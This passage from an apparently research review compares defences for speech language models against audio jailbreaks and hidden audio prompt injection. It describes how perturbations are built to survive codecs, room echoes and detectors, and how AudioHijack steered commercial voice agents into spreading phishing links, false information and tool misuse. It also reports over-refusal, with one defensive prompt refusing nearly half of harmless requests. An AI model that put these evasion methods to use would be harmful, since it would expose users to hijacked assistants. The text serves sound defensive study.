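Neural codecs have also been rated highly as a defence for speech language models. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) called them "the most effective defense" in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*. According to *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026), Sadasivan and colleagues found that their attack failed almost completely after compression with EnCodec. Roh and colleagues then showed that attackers who plan for compression can make perturbations that survive real codecs.

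This matters even to companies that have never thought of compression as a defence. Roh and colleagues note that phone and internet calls, voice messages and streaming uploads all pass through a codec before any model receives them. That compression may well ruin the perturbations of an attacker who didn't expect it.

But this compression is not a dependable safeguard. The formats are public standards, so attackers can run the same software themselves. The network operator usually picks the codec and bitrate to suit the connection, so the amount of compression can change from one call to the next. Some recordings are never compressed, for instance when a developer's service accepts uncompressed files. A company that tests its voice agent only over its own phone line could easily credit the model with robustness that came from the line.

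### A room as an unplanned defence

Air also changes a recording before the model receives it. Sound from a loudspeaker reaches a microphone directly and by way of the walls, floor and furniture, so the microphone picks up many delayed copies along with any background noise. If r describes the room's echoes and n is the noise, the microphone records

g(x) = r ∗ x + n

where r ∗ x, the convolution of the two, is the sum of copies of x delayed and scaled according to r. Moving the loudspeaker or the microphone changes r, so an attacker can rarely know it exactly.

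For AUDIOJAILBREAK, Chen, Song and colleagues played attacks in a 10-by-4-metre room with air conditioning, a ticking clock and conversation outside. In the append-only setting, one loudspeaker played an ordinary question, then another played the attacker's sound. Each stood a metre from the recording phone. As in the team's other append-only tests, an attack succeeded if the model gave one fixed, rude refusal, so the success rates don't measure harmful answers.

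The attack on Qwen-Audio never worked when the search for the sound ignored room effects, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. When the search allowed for a variety of rooms, the attack worked at least once in ten tries for every question with the loudspeakers on opposite sides of the phone, and for 70% of questions with both on the same side. The attacker with full control of the prompt, who wanted a harmful answer, succeeded on 88% of requests from two metres away.

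The team also repeated the append-only test on eight models at three distances, with the loudspeakers on opposite sides. The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over the eight models from the team's figures, with the lowest and highest single-model rates in brackets.

| Distance | Single tries | At least one of ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 78 (66–84) | 99 (94–100) |
| 2 metres | 60 (40–68) | 81 (40–92) |
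| 3 metres | 37 (22–44) | 60 (30–70) |

Tripling the distance weakens the direct sound by about 9.5 dB, while the echoes in a room stay at roughly the same level. Echoes and background noise therefore make up more of the recording, which would explain the decline.

At three metres, distance seems to have stopped the attack completely on some questions and left it fairly reliable on others. Overall, 37% of tries worked, but only 60% of questions had any success in ten tries. On those questions, about 62% of tries worked on average (37 ÷ 60). If every try had an independent 37% chance, nearly every question would have had at least one success.

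For comparison, Chen and colleagues played several earlier attacks through the air. One of these, which uses only spoken role-play with no perturbation, worked about as well as when they sent it as a file, presumably because the words stayed intelligible.

A defender can treat a room as a random transformation unknown to the attacker. Room acoustics completely stopped an attack that wasn't prepared for them, but an attack prepared for rooms in general still succeeded. Adding artificial echoes to incoming audio would probably have the same limitation, though this defence seems to be untested against spoken jailbreaks.

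### Attacks on commercial services

The same team's transfer attacks on GPT-4o-Audio succeeded on 0% of questions with full control of the prompt and on 13% to 34% in the append-only setting. These rates also count a question as a success if any of ten tries worked. If the tries were independent, a 34% rate would mean about 4% per try.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the 0% on GPT-4o-Audio reflects OpenAI's safety training and its filtering of inputs and outputs. That may be right, but the result could also occur without a hidden defence, because perturbations often fail to transfer between models. Transferred attacks of the same kind succeeded on at most 4% of requests to Qwen2-Audio, an open model that the team ran themselves without preprocessing.

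The append-only successes also do not prove that a perturbation survived whatever OpenAI does to incoming audio, because the spoken instruction in these sounds can work on its own. However, the success rate varied with the model used to compute the sound, which suggests that the perturbation had some effect.

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents stronger evidence about deployed services. Its attack, AudioHijack, is a prompt injection in which a third party hides a perturbation in audio, such as a meeting recording, that an innocent user later gives to an assistant. The perturbation steers the assistant away from what the user asked. Because the attack aims to control the assistant, the results are limited evidence of how well a model refuses harmful requests.

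The AudioHijack team prepared recordings using public models and sent them to one voice agent from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI. The table shows how often, in percent, each agent misbehaved as the team intended.

| Intended behaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral AI) | Voxtral Small (Mistral AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting unable to hear the audio | 88 | 97 | 57 |
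| Refusing the user's request | 98 | 93 | 65 |
| Giving false information | 83 | 55 | 37 |
| Passing on a phishing link | 67 | 52 | 14 |
| Taking on another persona | 53 | 71 | 55 |
| Misusing a software tool | 58 | 65 | 41 |

The attackers had an unusual advantage here because Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini have close public counterparts, on which the team could compute the perturbations directly. Voxtral Small shares its audio encoder with Voxtral Mini but has a larger language model, and the attack worked less well on it, especially when the reply had to contain an exact link. A service whose model has no close public counterpart would be harder to attack in this way.

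Most of the attacks on the first two agents worked despite any processing that these services applied to the uploaded audio. The failures are harder to interpret. The team sent only recordings that had already succeeded on a local model, and such recordings can fail on replay because the model's answers vary. The team also didn't know the instruction formats that the services used for tools. On Azure, 58% of the tool-misuse attacks succeeded, and the other 42% may have failed for these reasons rather than because a safeguard blocked them.

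In separate tests on models they ran themselves, Chen and colleagues adapted WaveGuard to detect AudioHijack. WaveGuard distorts a recording and measures how much the model's output changes, on the assumption that distortion disrupts an attack more than it disrupts ordinary speech. They tried quantisation, resampling, filtering and linear predictive coding, which rebuilds speech from a simplified model of the vocal tract. Detection scored below 0.6 with every distortion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

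The team thinks the distortions left too much of the perturbation in place. AudioHijack's perturbations are shaped to resemble natural reverberation and may be less fragile than the faint additions that earlier detectors targeted. The team didn't try perturbations hidden below the threshold of hearing, because previous work had found that simple filters remove them easily. The detection scores don't measure how often the attack still worked on the distorted audio, so these distortions remain untested as a preprocessing defence against AudioHijack.

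A detector based on the model's attention (how much weight the model gave to different parts of its input) did much better, catching 93% of the attacks. When the team adjusted the attack to avoid this detector, the detection rate fell to 69%, and the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points.

### What an outside tester cannot see

When a commercial service refuses a researcher's test audio, preprocessing may have broken the perturbation, the model may have recognised a harmful request, or a separate filter may have blocked the transcript or the answer. These causes look much the same from outside. Researchers can't use the audio processing that Google and OpenAI document to work out which one stopped a particular attack.

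A successful attack is more informative because it must have passed every active safeguard, but it doesn't show that any one of them is useless. A noise filter might stop nine in ten perturbations, and the researcher couldn't tell those failures from attacks that would have failed without the filter.

Providers can also change a service without announcing it. Two of the agents in the AudioHijack tests were available under names ending in "latest", which can refer to a different model from one month to the next. The tests on GPT-4o-Audio date from 2025 and provide little evidence about the voice models OpenAI has released since.

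When a provider hosts a model whose weights are public, outside researchers can estimate the combined effect of the provider's added defences. They can send the same recordings, chosen before anyone knows which will work, to the hosted model and to a local copy with matching instructions and settings. A consistent difference in the results would measure the effect of everything the provider has added. Someone inside the company would still have to switch off the defences one at a time to separate the effects of an audio filter, a transcript check and an output filter.

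## Experiments that add a protective signal or act later in the model

Even if preprocessing removes an attack perfectly, the model must still refuse the plain request. A defender can instead add a signal that makes the model more likely to refuse, or intervene after the audio has entered the model.

### How ALMGuard learns a protective signal

*ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adds a signal to every recording to make the model refuse. The defender computes one signal for each model, in the same way as an optimised perturbation. Jin, Cao and colleagues assume that safety-trained models have "safety shortcuts", input patterns that push the model towards refusing any request.

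The signal goes into the spectrogram, because the team found that changing the waveform did more harm to ordinary use. Training started from 50 harmful spoken requests, which the team disguised with three different attacks. Let M(a) be the spectrogram of an attacked recording a, and δ the protective signal. The training loss measures how far the model is from giving one fixed refusal, "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request":

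L = −Σ log P(next word of the refusal | M(a) + δ, refusal so far)

The loss would be about 0.8 if the model gave each of the eight words a 90% chance, and about 18 if it gave each a 10% chance. The software repeatedly shifts δ in the direction that lowers the loss and trims any value that exceeds a set limit. Because it does this over many attacked recordings, δ comes to make refusal more likely in general.

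When the signal covered all 128 frequency bands, it damaged the speech. Qwen2-Audio's word error rate rose from 6.9% to 26.9%, and penalising transcription errors during training only brought it down to 24.7%. The team therefore looked for bands that matter for refusal but not for understanding speech. For each band f, they scored

s = gₛ / (gₐ + ε)

where gₛ is how strongly small changes in the band affect the refusal loss, gₐ is how strongly they affect transcription, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A band with gₛ = 6 and gₐ = 2 scores 3. A band with 8 for both scores only 1, although it has more influence on refusal.

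Keeping only the 48 highest-scoring bands reduced the word error rate to 8.7%. The three training attacks succeeded 16.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.4% with the full signal and 70.7% without a defence.

Jin and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse the signal can perform on new attacks than on the training set. The proof assumes that the signal was chosen independently of the training recordings and that future attacks come from the same distribution as those recordings. But the team computed the signal from the training recordings, and attackers can invent new methods, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

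ALMGuard also requires more access to the model than adding noise or compressing the audio does. The defender needs the model's gradients to compute the signal and has to insert it between the spectrogram and the encoder. A company that rents a closed model can't do either, but the provider could.

### ALMGuard beside noise, smoothing and downsampling

The team compared ALMGuard with three simple audio transformations and two text prompts. One prompt, Self-Reminder, reminds the model to act responsibly, and the other, In-Context Defense, shows it two example refusals.

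Three of the attacks add sound to the request. AdvWave puts an optimised segment after it, AdvWave-P spreads a perturbation over it, and a universal prefix puts an optimised sound before it. The other three rely on words. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, the In-Context Attack supplies written examples of harmful compliance, and PAP uses persuasion. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni, Lyra-Base and Qwen2.5-Omni.

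| Defence | AdvWave | AdvWave-P | Universal prefix | PAIR | In-Context Attack | PAP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 68.5 | 29.3 | 39.1 | 18.3 | 41.2 | 41.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 15.0 | 22.4 | 15.4 | 35.5 | 21.2 | 42.9 | 25.4 |
| Local smoothing | 18.4 | 36.9 | 20.5 | 34.1 | 17.7 | 42.8 | 28.4 |
| Downsampling | 21.5 | 41.3 | 11.1 | 35.9 | 17.5 | 42.6 | 28.3 |
| Self-Reminder | 20.6 | 36.8 | 20.9 | 28.3 | 9.0 | 35.9 | 25.3 |
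| In-Context Defense | 22.3 | 27.7 | 20.2 | 24.7 | 2.3 | 32.4 | 21.6 |
| ALMGuard | 4.6 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 26.3 | 10.9 | 36.0 | 14.6 |

The paper's abstract gives 4.6% as the average for advanced attacks on speech models, but that is the AdvWave figure alone.

Noise, smoothing and downsampling all weakened the sound-based attacks but had almost no effect on the three word-based attacks, which succeeded 32% to 33% of the time on average with or without one of these defenses. ALMGuard lowered that average to 24%, the same as Self-Reminder but not as low as In-Context Defense, at 20%.

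Much of ALMGuard's lead over noise comes from LLaMA-Omni. On that model, AdvWave and AdvWave-P still succeeded 53% to 57% of the time after the three transformations. The transformations may well have broken the perturbations and still left a high success rate, because LLaMA-Omni answered 41% of plain harmful requests in the frequency-band experiment. ALMGuard cut the success rate of both attacks to about 3%, which a defence that only restores the plain request could hardly do on this model. On the other three models, noise worked better than ALMGuard against AdvWave, with an average attack success rate of 1.8% compared with 5.1%.

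ALMGuard lost most of its advantage when the attacker planned for it. Roughly two-thirds of AdvWave attacks on LLaMA-Omni succeeded when they were recomputed with the protective signal in place. Over 70% succeeded against every other defence in the comparison. Including smoothing in the attacker's search made the attack stronger than it had been with no defence, perhaps because the attacker found sounds that survive small changes.

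### What the protective signal costs

The next table shows how the defences affected harmless tasks. The first column is Qwen2-Audio's word error rate in percent. The other columns are a language model's ratings, from 1 to 10, of the quality of answers to questions about audio.

| Defence | Qwen2-Audio, word error rate | Qwen2-Audio, answers | LLaMA-Omni, answers | Lyra-Base, answers | Qwen2.5-Omni, answers |
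|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.85 | 6.25 | 4.95 | 2.81 | 7.26 |
| Gaussian noise | 12.14 | 5.65 | 4.67 | 2.86 | 7.27 |
| Local smoothing | 8.72 | 5.55 | 4.87 | 2.81 | 7.23 |
| Downsampling | 7.85 | 5.85 | 4.93 | 2.83 | 7.28 |
| Self-Reminder | 33.12 | 5.64 | 4.50 | 2.91 | 7.49 |
| In-Context Defense | 15.83 | 6.16 | 3.41 | 2.82 | 7.71 |
| ALMGuard | 8.70 | 5.69 | 4.68 | 2.96 | 6.02 |

On the first three models, ALMGuard lowered answer quality about as much as the simple transformations did, or less. On Qwen2.5-Omni, a signal limited to selected bands did not stop word-based attacks, so the team used all 128 bands, and the answer score fell from 7.26 to 6.02. Average attack success on this model was 20.7%, slightly below the 21.5% for In-Context Defense, which puts two example refusals in the prompt and raised the answer score to 7.71. In-Context Defense looks like the better choice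 for Qwen2.5-Omni.

Jin and colleagues did not report a benign refusal rate. This omission is significant because the signal is trained to trigger refusals, and transcription tests or questions about sound clips would rarely prompt one. Harmless questions about medicines or computer security would be a harder test.

A protective signal can also be ordinary speech. Jailbreak-AudioBench placed a spoken safety instruction before each clip, but some requests still drew harmful answers. Anyone who controls the incoming audio can add such an instruction without access to the model's gradients. But the instruction reaches the model through the same channel as the attacker's words, so an attacker could tell the model to ignore it.

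### Cleaned audio as input or as a reference

A denoiser's output normally replaces the recording, so the model loses any speech detail that the denoiser damages. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) proposed keeping the original recording as the input and using the denoised copy only as a reference.

The method compares how each neuron responds to the two versions. If A is a neuron's activation, meaning its output value, and L is the number of positions in the sequence, its sensitivity is

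ΔA = (1/L) × Σ |A(received) − A(reference)|

A neuron that gives 0.9 for the received audio and 0.2 for the reference at every position has a sensitivity of 0.7. The method selects the most sensitive few percent of neurons and replaces their activations with those from the reference, a step called activation patching. The other neurons keep their activations from the received audio. The method triples the computation needed for an answer, not counting the denoising.

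The team tested Qwen2-Audio with optimised perturbations in three synthetic voices. The table shows attack success rates in percent, converted from the team's defence success rates. Word error rates are for an easier and a harder set of read speech, and the last column is an answer score from 1 to 10.

| Defence | Attack success | Word error rate, easier | Word error rate, harder | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
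| None | 79.5 | 2.64 | 5.25 | 6.77 |
| White noise, quietest level | 2.4 | 7.25 | 21.30 | 5.96 |
| White noise, loudest level | 4.1 | 27.88 | 58.10 | 5.25 |
| Denoised audio as input | 0.8 | 3.40 | 6.80 | 6.28 |
| Patching 10% of neurons in the audio encoder | 0.1 | 2.86 | 6.27 | 6.41 |
| Patching 5% of neurons in the language model | 3.7 | 3.15 | 5.89 | 6.80 |
| Patching 20% of neurons in the language model | 1.0 | 3.66 | 6.69 | 6.83 |

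Only the harmless-speech columns directly test whether cleaned audio works better as an input or as a reference. In those columns, patching took its reference activations from the denoised copy, as it would in practice. For the attack column, the team took them from the original clean recording, before the attacker altered it, to keep the denoiser's errors out of the result. A real defender never has that recording.

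Patching with a denoised reference might therefore let more attacks through than the table shows. The increase may be small, since the denoiser alone stopped nearly all of these attacks. On harmless speech, patching with the reference usually degraded results less than denoising did, though patching 20% of the language model's neurons caused slightly more errors on the easier set. The answer scores come from a tenth of the benchmark, so the difference between 6.77 and 6.83 means little.

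The attack success rates also depend on a crude judge that matched phrases such as "Sure" or "I cannot" and could count a garbled answer as safe. Adding a constant to 0.1% of the encoder's neurons cut attack success to zero but raised the word error rate to 86%. Heavy white noise may have lowered attack success for a similar reason.

The attackers in this test could read the model's weights, but they computed their perturbations against the undefended model. Djanibekov and colleagues don't report an attack that accounts for the patching or the denoiser, so the 0.8% for denoising can be compared with results from other experiments in which the attackers didn't know about the defense.

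### Guards and defensive prompts

In their ten-model comparison, Feng and colleagues tested VoiceShield, a guard that blocks recordings it classifies as harmful, and a written defensive prompt that tells the speech language model how to treat spoken requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with benign refusal rates in the last column.

| Attack | Plain request | Explicit jailbreak wording | Role-play | Hidden among harmless tasks | Voice search | Signal search | Average | Benign refusals |
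|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.1 | 17.6 | 37.6 | 16.5 | 45.8 | 22.3 | 24.5 | 17.1 |
| VoiceShield | 4.4 | 0.4 | 16.2 | 15.2 | 44.1 | 18.9 | 16.5 | 30.7 |
| Defensive prompt | 0.3 | 7.3 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 9.8 | 2.2 | 6.4 | 46.1 |

The averages include plain requests, which are not attacks. Without them, the three averages are 28.0%, 19.0% and 7.7%.

VoiceShield stopped almost all requests with explicit jailbreak wording but did little against the two repeated-sampling searches, which succeeded if any one of 20 versions got past both the guard and the model. The guard added 0.14 seconds per request.

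The defensive prompt cut the success rate of the voice search to 9.8% and that of the signal search to 2.2%. Undoing every signal edit would still have left the signal search at 7.1%.

As a side effect, the models refused nearly half of the harmless requests. The benchmark's harmless requests were chosen to resemble the harmful ones in subject, so everyday users would probably see fewer refusals. Even so, out of 200 harmful and harmless requests, the number that all ten models answered fell from 23 to 2.

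Feng and colleagues did not test noise, compression or denoising as a defence, so the study can't show whether preprocessing would have achieved a similar reduction with fewer refusals.

### Checking the answer instead of the audio

A filter that checks the model's answer doesn't need to undo any disguise in the recording. In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested two such filters, LLaMA-Guard and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, along with three defensive prompts. They ran eight attacks on 12 models, using 246 harmful requests. The table shows average attack success rates in percent. Its last column averages plain requests and all eight attacks, including some not shown.

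| Defence | Type | Plain request | Persuasion, 40 versions | Audio edits, 600 versions | AdvWave | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.5 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 96.2 | 53.7 |
| LLaMA-Guard | Answer filter | 0.4 | 82.1 | 37.8 | 81.0 | 35.7 |
| Azure | Answer filter | 12.6 | 84.2 | 42.0 | 80.6 | 43.1 |
| JailbreakBench | Prompt | 11.9 | 82.5 | 40.8 | 84.4 | 43.7 |
| FigStep | Prompt | 9.2 | 74.6 | 30.4 | 78.6 | 40.5 |
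| AdaShield | Prompt | 9.4 | 57.2 | 30.2 | 75.9 | 34.1 |

LLaMA-Guard caught nearly every harmful answer to plain requests but far fewer when the attacker could try many versions of a request. This may be because persuasive or indirect wording also produces answers that are less obviously harmful.

AdaShield had the lowest average, but it reduced accuracy on spoken multiple-choice questions by as much as 6.3%. The answer filters had little effect on accuracy, and they also slowed successful attacks. Among requests that still got through Azure's filter, the audio-edit attack needed 118 tries on average, up from 58 with no defence.

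### Training the model to resist

Adversarial training changes the model itself. Software computes perturbations that make the current model comply with harmful requests, trains the model to refuse the perturbed recordings, and then computes new perturbations against the updated model.

The survey by Feng and colleagues describes a 2025 study by Alexos, Peri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on SpeechGuard. The study used adversarial training on synthetic harmful recordings to make a small speech model safer than standard safety training did. Feng and colleagues give no success rates, and they warn that such methods need costly training and a lot of data. In principle, adversarial training has an advantage over noise flooding because the model learns from attacks computed against its current weights, but it may not help against kinds of attack that were missing from the training.

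### Which results are comparable

ALMGuard's experiments are the closest to a like-for-like comparison between preprocessing and other defences, because every method faced the same attacks, models and judge. They still favour ALMGuard somewhat, because the paper trained its signal on three of the six attacks and tested each simple transformation at only one strength. It also ran everything only once. The universal prefix is a fairer test because the signal was not trained on it. ALMGuard let through 1.9% of these attacks, against 11% to 21% for the three transformations.

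Results are much harder to compare across papers, even when the model is the same and the requests are undisguised. LLaMA-Omni answered none of the plain harmful requests in SPIRIT's test, 41% in the frequency-band experiment, and 59% in JALMBench. The papers used different requests, synthetic voices and judges. A defence that left attack success at 20% would look harmful compared with SPIRIT's figure but excellent compared with JALMBench's.

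Experiments can also use the same name for different attacks. In the ALMGuard experiments, AdvWave uses the model's gradients to compute a sound. Peng and colleagues used a version in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the words of the request. Audio preprocessing could disrupt the computed sound but would have little to remove from the rewritten request, so comparing AdaShield's 75.9% with ALMGuard's 4.6% does not show which defence is stronger.

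None of these four studies tested preprocessing together with a guard, although Jin and colleagues suggest combining ALMGuard with other defences, and Peng and colleagues recommend using several layers. The ALMGuard results give some reason to expect a benefit from combining defences, because noise worked better against most sound-based attacks and In-Context Defense worked better against word-based ones. Using the better of the two against each attack would give an average attack success rate of 18.7%, compared with 25.4% for noise alone and 21.6% for In-Context Defense alone.

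Combining noise with a guard or a prompt might not achieve that, because noise could make the guard or prompt less reliable, and both defences could fail on the same requests. A test would need to run the same attacks with neither defence, each alone and both together, and let the attacker plan for the combination. It would also need to count refusals of harmless requests, since VoiceShield alone nearly doubled them.

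## Measured costs to ordinary speech

When Peri and colleagues asked a speech model about urbanisation and local water systems, it answered with a discussion of the organisation of facts and logical arguments, apparently because it had misrecognised one word. It didn't refuse, so this failure would not be counted in a benign refusal rate. If the question had been harmful, the same mistake would have counted in the defence's favour.

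Preprocessing can cause misheard words, less useful answers, more refusals and longer waits for ordinary users. Each effect needs its own measurement. One wrong word in a long question barely changes the word error rate but can ruin the answer. A damaged recording may also still have a low word error rate, because the strongest recognisers can correct mispronounced words. *FocalCodec* (2025) avoids these recognisers in its tests for that reason.

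A speech model can appear safer because it misunderstands questions. Peri and colleagues found that SpeechGPT answered 53.3% of typed harmful questions safely and 61.3% of spoken ones, but many of its answers to the spoken questions were off topic. The share of answers that were both safe and relevant was 53.3% for typed questions and 43.9% for spoken ones. On harmless questions, the share of helpful answers fell from 92% with typed input to 63% with spoken input.

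### Helpfulness under added noise

Peri and colleagues also measured how noise flooding affects helpfulness, using 100 harmless questions on subjects such as programming, logic and rewriting text. The table gives the percentage of questions that received a helpful answer.

| Model | No noise | Noise at 60 dB | Noise at 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-FlanT5, pre-trained | 42 | 35 | 30 |
| S-Mistral, pre-trained | 79 | 70 | 71 |
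| S-Mistral-FT, pre-trained | 81 | 73 | 69 |

The conclusion that the noise had little effect on usefulness seems generous. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, S-Mistral-FT lost about one in seven of its helpful answers and S-FlanT5 lost more than a quarter. Even the much fainter noise at 60 dB lowered each model's helpfulness by 7 to 9 points.

With only 100 questions and helpfulness near 80%, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 11 points between two conditions, so no single drop in the table is very reliable. All six comparisons went the same way, which suggests a real loss, although they share the same questions and so aren't independent. Reliably detecting a 2-point loss would take roughly 6,500 questions per condition, or fewer if the analysis compares answers to the same question. A step that spoiled none of 100 questions could still have a true failure rate as high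 as 3%.

The recordings were also unusually easy because the synthetic voice came from the same in-house system that produced the models' training speech, so the test provides little evidence about real voices in noisy rooms. Peri and colleagues did not measure helpfulness at 24 dB, the level they used against the attacker who expected noise.

### Codecs on read and conversational speech

A neural codec can leave clean read English almost as easy to transcribe. Prescott and colleagues found that using very few codebooks made harmless speech harder to transcribe, but that the error rate levelled off at a moderate number. They plot these rates without listing them, but their attack results give a rough upper bound. Without a codec, wav2vec 2.0 had a word error rate of 3.9% on clean speech. With each of the three neural codecs, it was 5.7% or lower under at least one of the attacks. Harmless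 speech should be no harder to transcribe than attacked speech, so the codecs probably added less than 2 percentage points.

Other codecs do more damage. *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) reports word error rates on the same collection of read English. The rate was 5.3% for DAC at 6,000 bits a second, 5.5% for Mimi at 1,100, and 11.4% for WavTokenizer at 900. A version of WavTokenizer that produces 40 codes a second had a rate of 24.4%. Bitrate alone doesn't reliably predict the error rate, since the better WavTokenizer had about twice Mimi's error rate at a similar bitrate.

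Noisier recordings have a higher error rate even before processing. In *SAC* (2025), the original recordings in a harder set of read English had a word error rate of 4.6%, compared with 2.2% in the clean set. Passing the harder set through X-Codec at 1,000 bits a second raised its rate to 7.0%.

Conversation seems to suffer much more. Okocha and Grant (2026), in *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?*, passed 49 recordings of African-accented English dialogue through seven codecs. For some of them, the table shows Whisper large-v3's word error rate and the equal error rate of a system that identifies speakers by voice, both as percentages.

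| Codec and setting | Word error rate | Speaker equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No codec | 17.3 | – |
| DAC, 8 kbps | 29.7 | 0.0 |
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 32.5 | 1.8 |
| EnCodec, 3 kbps | 37.3 | 2.0 |
| FocalCodec, 50 Hz | 34.9 | 4.1 |
| SemantiCodec, 0.31 kbps | 76.2 | 3.6 |
| WavTokenizer, smallest setting | 68.5 | 16.1 |

The rise of about 12 points in word error rate with DAC may overstate the errors caused by compression. The rate was about the same at 8, 16 and 24 kbps, so some other part of the processing may have caused many of the errors. DAC's character error rate was nearly as high as its word error rate, which can happen when whole passages are missing from a transcript. The paper also gives a word error rate of 21.2% for DAC at 8 kbps, apparently on the same 49 recordings and with the same recogniser. Using that figure, the rise is about 4 points.

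Okocha and Grant recovered most of the smaller loss without changing the recogniser. They adapted the codec to 35 hours of African-accented speech, which brought the 21.2% down to 17.8%. This is encouraging for a company that controls its codec but not its model. However, they did not test attacks, and a codec that preserves more detail may also help an attacker.

### When cleaning makes recognition worse

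A denoiser can make recordings sound cleaner and still increase recognition errors. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When De-noising Hurts*, using 500 mock medical consultations in English recorded by employees of an Indian health company. They added three kinds of noise at three levels, ran the widely used denoiser MetricGAN+, and compared transcripts from four recognisers before and after denoising. Two of the recognisers are speech language models: Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and Parrotlet-a, which joins Whisper's encoder to a medical language model.

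Denoising raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition, including those with the original recordings. The next table shows results for loud background noise, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. The word error rate excludes formatting differences, such as "5mg" for "five milligrams".

| Recogniser | Noisy recording | After denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.8 | 25.8 |
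| Parakeet | 10.9 | 16.8 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 7.3 | 12.3 |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.2 | 9.2 |

Denoising worsened performance by 1.3 to 3.2 points on recordings with no added noise, which is the more relevant result for a defence that processes every request.

The worst results came with white noise, the kind that noise flooding uses. At the loudest level, the noise alone raised Whisper's error rate by 9.7 points, and denoising raised it by another 34.9. Gemini's error rate rose by 46.6 points after denoising. AudioPure's denoiser was trained to remove such noise and may do much less harm. A defender should still compare any purifier with the noise alone, which protected speaker verification almost as well.

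The study covers only one denoiser. In the SPIRIT experiments, a different denoiser raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate on clean read speech by less than one percentage point.

Source separation, the method behind music removal, had a similar problem. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (Islam, Nahar and Hamid, 2026) used SAM-Audio, a general audio separator, to extract the speech from noisy recordings before Whisper transcribed them. On English, separation brought the audio closer to the clean original for 72% of recordings, yet the word error rate of Whisper's "base" version rose from 10.5% to 21.7%. On Bengali travel videos with traffic, music and overlapping voices, Whisper large-v3's error rate rose from 65.8% to 77.4%.

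Some of the other results suggest a fault in the set-up. On the unprocessed English recordings, Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 119%, far worse than the much smaller base version. But separation also raised error rates by about 9 to 11 points for the three versions of Whisper that worked normally on English.

Islam and colleagues suggest that separation leaves artefacts unlike anything in the recogniser's training data, though they note that their experiments don't establish the cause. Whisper was trained on a large amount of noisy audio, so it may handle ordinary noise better than the artefacts left by removing it. Cleaning can help when developers design it together with the recogniser. Islam and colleagues cite a denoiser that cut errors by more than 30% on one benchmark, and gains from retraining a recogniser alongside enhancement. Preprocessing is most attractive to companies that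 rent a closed model, but they can't retrain it.

### Speakers an average can hide

If preprocessing raises the word error rate by 20 points for one user in twenty and doesn't change it for anyone else, the average rises by only one point. Tests on English read aloud, mostly by fluent adults, can easily miss such a group.

Okocha and Grant's results raise a concern about accents, but they can't show how much of the loss came from accent, because the recordings were also conversational and the study had no matching dialogue in American or British English. *CleanCodec* (2026) found that the output of codecs with low token rates became much less intelligible on speech unlike their training data, including a Mandarin dataset and one of expressive English. *FocalCodec*, trained only on English, also lost intelligibility in other languages at its lower bitrates.

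People with dysarthria, a condition that weakens control of the muscles used in speech, could gain or lose from purification. De Groot, Patel and colleagues (2025) hypothesised in *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* that a diffusion model might move such speech closer to typical speech and make it easier to recognise. But a purifier trained on typical speech might also replace an unusual pronunciation with the wrong sound. The transcript would then look fluent but have a different meaning, and a listener might not notice.

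Speed normalisation has more predictable problems. If the software aimed for 4 syllables a second, it would double the speed of someone who speaks at 2, which could shorten consonants that were already indistinct. It may also count syllables repeated because of a stammer as fast speech, and slow down speech that needed no change.

### When the sound is part of the request

Some requests depend on sounds that preprocessing removes. A user who plays a song and asks for its title gets no useful answer if the system passes on only the voice. Someone asking about a strange car engine noise has the same problem if a denoiser removes it. The word error rate could still be zero in both cases, because the user's words are intact.

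Transcribing and resynthesizing speech loses the most information. It discards the speaker's tone, which may determine whether "That's just great" is praise or a complaint. A standard synthetic voice also hides who is speaking, so an assistant couldn't tell a parent from a child or distinguish the speakers in a meeting by voice. Some codecs have a milder form of this effect. According to *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026), certain decoders regenerate speech with the clean characteristics of their training data. The result can sound more natural than the original but be less faithful to it.

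In *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*, Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured what neural codecs keep at each depth. They rebuilt speech from the first few codebooks of 17 codecs and ran classifiers on the original and rebuilt versions. They then recorded the depth at which agreement between the classifiers' outputs for the two versions reached 90% of its value with all the codebooks.

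A speaker's sex needed the fewest codebooks to be preserved. Age group and voice quality, such as a husky or nasal voice, needed the most, with accent, emotion and non-verbal sounds in between. Fluent speech and disfluencies, such as repeated sounds, needed about 30% to 40% of the available codebooks, or roughly the first three or four of eight. Laughter needed fewer codebooks than sneezing.

A defender who uses only a few codebooks to remove a perturbation may therefore preserve the words and the speaker's sex but lose signs of age or distress. Using all the codebooks doesn't guarantee that these signs survive, because the 90% is relative to the codec's own best result. *AffectCodec* (2026) reports that existing codecs systematically lose emotional information. Its own codec improved on them most at 3 kbps or less.

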